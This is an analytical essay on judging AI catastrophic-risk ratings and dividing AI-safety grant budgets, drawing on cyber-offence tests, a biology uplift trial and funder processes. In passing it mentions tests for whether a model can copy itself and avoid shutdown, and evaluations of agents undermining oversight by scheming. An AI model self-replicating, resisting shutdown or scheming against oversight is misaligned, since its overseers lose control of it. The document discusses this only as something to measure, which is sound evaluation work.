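Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were even weaker cruxes. However, sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory would, which gives funders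 a reason to pay for tests.

Another commenter argued that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. The tournament results weaken that point, since superforecasters did worse than experts on the four AI questions. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

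### Cyber-offence and the December 2026 test

In autumn 2025, the MIT experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a much harder test of what models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

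| Model | Runs that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

In April 2026, the best model had broken into a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The institute had spent five months building the harder network, but it underestimated the models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer" than it did.

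The result supports the experts who took AI hacking seriously in 2025, but it can't show whether 21% was right. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the public would find it harder to get the same help. A misconfiguration also gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them.

Other tests still show limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a test on real software and hardware. AISI nevertheless thinks its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal, or that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help.

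How much a test result should change a severity rating depends on two estimates behind the rating, the chance that models will gain the capability and the chance of catastrophe if they do. If one expert sees a 60% chance that models will gain the capability by 2030 and a 35% chance of catastrophe if they do, multiplying these gives 21%. A test that convinces this expert that the capability exists raises the estimate to 35%. Another expert might have reached about 21% by multiplying a 95% chance of the capability by a 22% chance of catastrophe if it exists. The same test would raise that expert's estimate only to 22%.

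AISI tested only the first part, and the second part also depends on what attackers and defenders do. A funder who knows only that both experts said 21% can't tell which expert should change their mind.

### Biology and the trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on biology seems to point the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the process of building a virus. A random half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

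The trial also had a companion forecasting survey, which makes it a rare direct test of expert judgement about AI and biology:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely. In the tournament, people had underestimated AI's test scores, but here they overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. A funder therefore can't correct expert ratings by raising or lowering them all.

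So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose a funder thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. With a 5% false positive rate, the chance of seeing no significant difference is 64% if AI doubles the odds and 95% if it has no effect. Seeing no significant difference should therefore lower the funder's probability that AI doubles the odds from 50% to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%.

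Other results from the trial suggest some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

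The trial provides little evidence about people who already have training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Most importantly, participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. An expert who expected those models to help novices a great deal should lower their estimate of that help, but may still have good reason to worry about later models or skilled users.

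### How fast ratings age

Expert ratings can go out of date before publication. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI measures the hacking tasks models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, when the MIT survey was closing, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection.

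Over two years, doubling every 8 months multiplies the length of the tasks by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. An expert who relied on the earlier estimate would expect far weaker models by late 2027 than one who answered three months later. Reassuring results also become outdated. The biology trial ended in August 2025, so by December 2026 the newest models it tested were more than a year old.

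Some parts of a rating go out of date more slowly than others. The damage from shutting down a hospital's computers probably changes little from year to year, while the chance that a model can do it may change in months. Organisers could ask about the two separately, repeating the capability question every six months and the damage question every few years. They could also agree on events that trigger an early update, such as a model beating a test much sooner than the test's builders expected.

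### Calibration questions for a funder

Questions about the future are better than questions about the past, because AI experts may already know past results, and AI models may have seen them in training. A funder starting in December 2026 could use this set:

| Question | Latest figure | Resolution date |
|---|---|---|
| What is the highest share of Hard challenges that Irregular has reported any model solving? | 39% for GPT-6 Astra | 31 March 2027 |
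| What is the lowest median cost of breaking into Zero Energy that AISI has reported? | $168 | 30 June 2027 |
| In AISI's newest estimate, how many months does the length of hacking tasks take to double? | 4.7 in February 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| In AISI's next test with active defenders, what share of runs does the best model complete? | Zero Energy had no active defenders | 30 September 2027 |
| In a repeat of the novice trial with 2027 models, how many times as likely are AI users to complete the core tasks? | 0.79 with mid-2025 models | 31 December 2027 |
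| How many nationally significant incidents does Britain's National Cyber Security Centre count in its 2027 annual review? | The count in its 2026 review | 31 December 2027 |
| Does METR or a similar group report in 2027 that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help? | Yes or no | 31 December 2027 |

For the first six questions, experts would give low, middle and high values, as in Cooke's method. For the last, they would give a probability, and the organiser would score it by squaring its distance from the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. An expert who says 80% gets 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. The organiser should drop any question whose source publishes no result by the date. The funder may have to pay for the repeat of the novice trial. The funder should also collect the forecasts before anyone sees the data.

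The first four questions all depend partly on how fast models improve at hacking, so they provide less evidence than four independent questions would. The incident count and the novice trial depend more on what people do with the models. Seven questions are too few to rank experts precisely, but asking a similar set every six months would give each expert about 14 within the first year.

The organiser should also ask experts in advance how each answer would change their severity ratings. An expert might say that a model completing most runs against active defenders would raise their estimate of a cyber catastrophe from 20% to 30%. If a model does this and the estimate stays at 20%, the organiser can ask why.

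## Using ratings to divide a budget

A funder should choose the next grant by its marginal value, the good that another dollar would do given what everyone already spends. Even if a ranking is perfectly accurate, the top risk shouldn't automatically get the most money. It may already have enough for its best projects, while good projects on a lesser risk still need funding.

### Why the top risk may not get the money

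Suppose risk A has a weight of 10 and already receives $40 million a year, while risk B has a weight of 6 and receives $5 million. The weights combine importance and tractability. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of the spending on a risk does the same amount of good. If *w* is the weight and *x* is the spending in millions of dollars, then:

total good = *w* ln(*x*)

marginal value per million = *w* / *x*

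The marginal value is 10/40 = 0.25 for A and 6/5 = 1.2 for B, so the next dollar does nearly five times as much good on B, the lower-ranked risk. B's marginal value falls as its funding grows, but after a new $10 million it is still 6/15 = 0.4, which is above A's 0.25, so all of the $10 million should go to B.

| Use of the new $10 million | Good done |
|---|---|
| All to A, the higher-ranked risk | 2.2 |
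| Split in proportion to the weights | 4.8 |
| All to B | 6.6 |

The logarithm is an assumption, but other curves can give similar answers. If the good done rises with the square root of spending, B should get $9.6 million. If returns never diminish, A should get the whole sum, and only in that case can the funder simply follow the ranking. The logarithmic formula fails for a risk that nobody funds yet, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable.

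The weights have to be true ratios, so that doubling the money for a risk with weight 6 does 60% as much good as doubling it for one with weight 10. Ratio judgements can provide such weights but averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can't, so a funder shouldn't put the IAPS or MIT scores straight into the formula.

### Which rating errors change the decision

Suppose the experts overrated B and its true weight is 3. If B received all the new money, its marginal value would fall to 3/15 = 0.2, below A's 0.25. The funder should instead split the money so that the two marginal values are equal, which gives B about $7.7 million and A about $2.3 million.

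| B's true weight | Best split of $10 million | Good lost by giving B everything |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All to B | none |
| 3 | $7.7 million to B, $2.3 million to A | 2% |
| 2 | $4.2 million to B, $5.8 million to A | 15% |
| 1 | All to A | 51% |

B's weight could fall to 3.75, or A's could rise to 16, without changing the decision. Even if B's weight is half what the experts thought, a funder who relies on their rating loses very little. A sixfold error is much more serious, and errors that large are plausible because Sempere's raters often differed by orders of magnitude.

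If the experts exaggerate both weights by the same factor, the budget split stays the same, but the error would matter to someone choosing between AI safety and a different cause.

Mistakes about existing spending can matter as much as mistakes about the weights. If other funders already spend $20 million on B rather than $5 million, the best split is about $6.3 million for B and $3.8 million for A. Manifund's estimates of what donors give include guesses and double counting, so a funder might learn more from a few phone calls to other funders than from another survey.

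### Recommenders who state marginal values

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says it asks its raters, called recommenders, for marginal values directly. For every application, each recommender draws up a function giving the value of the next dollar at each grant size. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever they value most at that point. They discuss the results and revise their functions. The funders draw up similar functions for the recommenders, so a funder can trust one recommender with the first million dollars but prefer another for the second.

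In 2025, twelve recommenders advising Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, recommended grants worth $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

The fund then reran the calculation with an imaginary $5 million or $15 million more. The results, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), show why the size of a grant is a poor guide to the value of the next dollar:

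| Organisation | Recommended | Share of $5 million more | Share of $15 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, received the largest recommendation in the round. A new donor who copied that choice would have given money to a group that the recommenders thought had little use for more.

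A new platform extends the process to many funders at once. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected $15 million to $25 million in its first round. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. This avoids the common problem of each funder holding back in the hope that the other will pay.

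### Scores and a threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to early projects, used a simpler method. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score passed a threshold. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of $34,600.

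The threshold rose when money was short. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) uses fictional but representative grants to show donors what each level of funding would add:

| Budget for six months | Average score needed | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher to develop a new approach to interpretability |
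| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $10,000 for a workshop on project management |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't find particularly impactful |

A donor deciding whether to give to the fund should look at the grants near the threshold, because extra donations would fund those. The managers also scored those grants most carefully. They mainly wanted to know whether an application would pass, so a grant scored 5 wasn't necessarily worth twice as much as one scored 2.5.

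The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) describes a similar rule, with a threshold probably between 2.5 and 3. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that the other managers read the investigator's written assessment before they score. This saves time, but if the investigator has misunderstood the project, the other managers may repeat the mistake in their scores. Asking one manager to score from the application alone would be an easy check.

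The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026) sets aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million for a successor.

### Calls for proposals

Some funders choose a research area first and then ask for proposals within it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed in April 2025, is an example from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It asked for tests of four kinds of ability in AI agents:

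- automating AI research;
- adapting quickly to new adversarial environments;
- undermining human oversight, for example by scheming or persuasion;
- cyber-offence.

Applicants could propose tests of other abilities if they explained how those abilities were necessary for a catastrophe. A call like this makes proposals easier to compare, since they address similar problems. But the funder makes the largest choice, between research areas, before anyone scores a proposal.

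The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also began with a call for applications. It received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Reviewers rejected about seven in eight applications at the first stage but only two in five at the second, where the differences between applications were probably harder to see.

In these accounts, none of the funders cites a published expert ranking, such as the IAPS or MIT one, as a basis for its decisions. Open Philanthropy credits its list of abilities to an earlier prioritisation by one person, Holden Karnofsky, and its call closed a month before IAPS published its survey. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $572,000 for IAPS in 2025 but didn't mention the survey in its announcement. Funders' staff may still consult such rankings informally.

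### Average scores or one strong backer

The funds also differ in how much support a project needs from its raters. Suppose three managers at the Long-Term Future Fund had scored an application 5, 1 and 1. The average of 2.3 would have passed the old threshold of 2.0 but failed at 2.5 or 2.9. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which designed its process to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", the enthusiastic rater could have funded the project alone.

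The case for a single backer is strongest when a few projects do most of the good. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few big successes to justify the rest. An average score can miss such projects. Suppose each extra point on a scale means ten times as much value:

| Project | Five raters' values | Average value | Scores | Average score |
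|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| Bold | 100, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20.8 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 |

The steady project has the higher average score, but the bold one has the higher average value. A funder could therefore solve this problem by averaging values instead of scores, without letting one rater decide.

A single-backer rule has the opposite weakness, because the most enthusiastic rater is often the one who has overestimated the project the most. If 12 raters judge a worthless project and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest rating will be about 1.6 points too high on average. With three raters, it would be about 0.8 points too high, so the rule becomes more lenient as the panel grows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund limits this by giving each recommender a share of the budget, so backing a weak project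 leaves less money for better ones.

The 2025 round shows how differently the two rules can spend money. Alongside the real recommenders, the fund ran an artificial one that used the average of everyone's functions. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, to 31 of the 88 grants listed. Here are some of the largest differences:

| Organisation | From individual recommenders | From the average |
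|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $325,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI | $243,000 | $676,000 |

A zero doesn't necessarily mean the average recommender thought a project was poor. It had much less money than the other recommenders combined, and they may already have given the project all it could use. The table also can't show which rule chose better grants. To find out, a fund could allocate half its budget by each rule and, three years later, have the results judged by outsiders who don't know which rule chose which grant.

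In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recent recommender calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but considers the funding decisions "moderately good". The recommender guesses that the decisions probably achieve more than half the value a better system could with the same money. This estimate is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and it doesn't separate the effect of the backing rule from that of other problems, such as slowness.

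Relying on one backer is most dangerous when a project could do harm. At least two recommenders publicly opposed the 2025 grant to Ovelle Bio, but the fund still recommended $667,000. Lightcone Commons also has no way for one funder to block another's grant. This protects unpopular ideas, but it also lets one person out of 12 fund a dangerous experiment that they wrongly think is safe.

### Drawing lots

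If raters can't tell the best proposals apart, a funder could draw lots among the sound ones, as Forscher and colleagues suggest. The main evidence that raters can't is the low agreement among reviewers of strong NIH applications and of the TASTE proposals.

Even when raters agree little, choosing the highest-scoring proposals beats a lottery on average, provided the scores carry some information and no bias cancels it out. For example, suppose a shortlist like AISI's has 101 proposals for 60 grants, and the average scores have a reliability of 0.2. If the scores and the true values follow bell curves, the 60 highest-scoring proposals would be better than 60 random ones by about 0.29 standard deviations of true value, compared with 0.65 under perfect judgement.

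The main advantages of a lottery are that it saves reviewers time and is fair. Reviewers can stop assessing a proposal once they know it is sound. Drawing winners at random also prevents favouritism towards friends, which is a real concern in a small field. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding the money.

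A lottery would also give funders evidence they lack about how much difference their money makes. The winners and losers differ only by chance, so funders could compare their work two years later. With 30 winners and 30 losers the comparison would be rough, but several funds could combine their results.

A sensible lottery would fund the proposals rated well above the cut-off and draw lots only among those near it. If three raters score each proposal and one rater's typical error is 1 point, the difference between two proposals' average scores has a typical error of √(2/3), or about 0.8 points, so a gap of half a point is weak evidence that one proposal is better.

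### When to build an explicit model

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere recommends quick comparisons for minor decisions and explicit models for important ones. An explicit model estimates each step from the grant to the reduction in harm, so a funder can look for the weakest step.

The weakest step in Sempere's model of the Oxford governance group was the claim that the group's work raised the chance of AI going well from 50% to 55%. Sempere chose this increase mostly because Allan Dafoe, the group's founder, had a senior strategy job at DeepMind. He thought a better estimate could be anywhere from under half a percentage point to more than five. A funder who doubted the model would know to check this estimate first, perhaps by asking people at DeepMind what the group had changed.

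The version of the model that uses ranges also contains an error. Multiplying the published ranges gives an average reduction in risk of about 0.05%, a tenth of the 0.52% that Sempere reported.

This error probably wouldn't have changed the decision. Sempere cites an estimate by Linch Zhang that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. At that price, a reduction of 0.05 points is worth at least $500 million, compared with a grant of $429,770. The model's estimate would have to be more than 1,000 times too high for the grant to be worth less than it cost. However, the group's other funders may deserve part of the credit, and Zhang's price is a rough judgement.

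The cost of a model depends on how much research each step needs. If a model takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $4,000, which is 12% of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant but 0.4% of a $1 million grant. Quick ratings, at Sempere's 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, would cost roughly 1% of that average grant. Sempere hopes that reusable templates will make models cheaper, since many grants reduce risk in similar ways.

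Even a $50,000 grant may deserve a model if some raters think it could do serious harm, because listing the steps shows exactly where the raters disagree. A model helps less when nobody has any basis for the numbers, because multiplying five guesses can look more rigorous than making one overall guess without being more accurate.

### Whether another round is worth its price

More ratings are worth paying for only if they could change what the funder does. Return to risks A and B, and suppose the funder thinks two weights for B are equally likely. A new round of ratings would identify the correct one 70% of the time. The table shows how much bigger the budget would have to be to do the same amount of good without the information:

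| Possible weights for B | Value of knowing the true weight | Value of a round that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 3 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 6 or 1 | $2.3 million | $340,000 |

In the first case, the round is worthless because B gets everything whatever the result. Even if the result points to a weight of 3, there is still a 30% chance that the weight is 6, so the expected weight is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9, which is above the 3.75 threshold. In the second case, a result pointing to 1 lowers the expected weight to 2.5, which is below the threshold, so $4 million moves to A.

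A round with 20 experts who each spend five hours at $100 an hour costs $10,000, plus the organiser's time. It would easily pay for itself in the second case. The funder can do this calculation roughly by writing down, before the survey, which results would change how it divides the budget and how likely they are.

The 70% is the hardest number to justify. Asking more people with the same assumptions may barely improve it, since their errors are correlated. Asking experts who hold competing views, or asking again after an important new test result, is more likely to change the estimate.

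Existing raters may also need more time rather than more colleagues. Zvi (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund officially had 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Zvi spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time.

If the 12 recommenders in 2025 had also worked 30 hours each, they would have directed about $95,000 per hour of work. An extra hour that improved the use of that money by 1% would be worth $950. The stakes may be similar this year, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

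Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%, so a $20 million round would cost about $1 million in fees before any discounts. Habryka suggests that funders spend about 10 hours choosing which evaluators to trust, or about 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves.

The fund manager who announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, however, doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the largest obstacle to spending billions well, and puts more weight on noticing important ideas that others have overlooked. Raters can't score those ideas until someone proposes them as projects. For a new idea, a small grant may also be more informative than another survey. EA Funds reports that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. The pilot's results could then give raters better evidence than a proposal.
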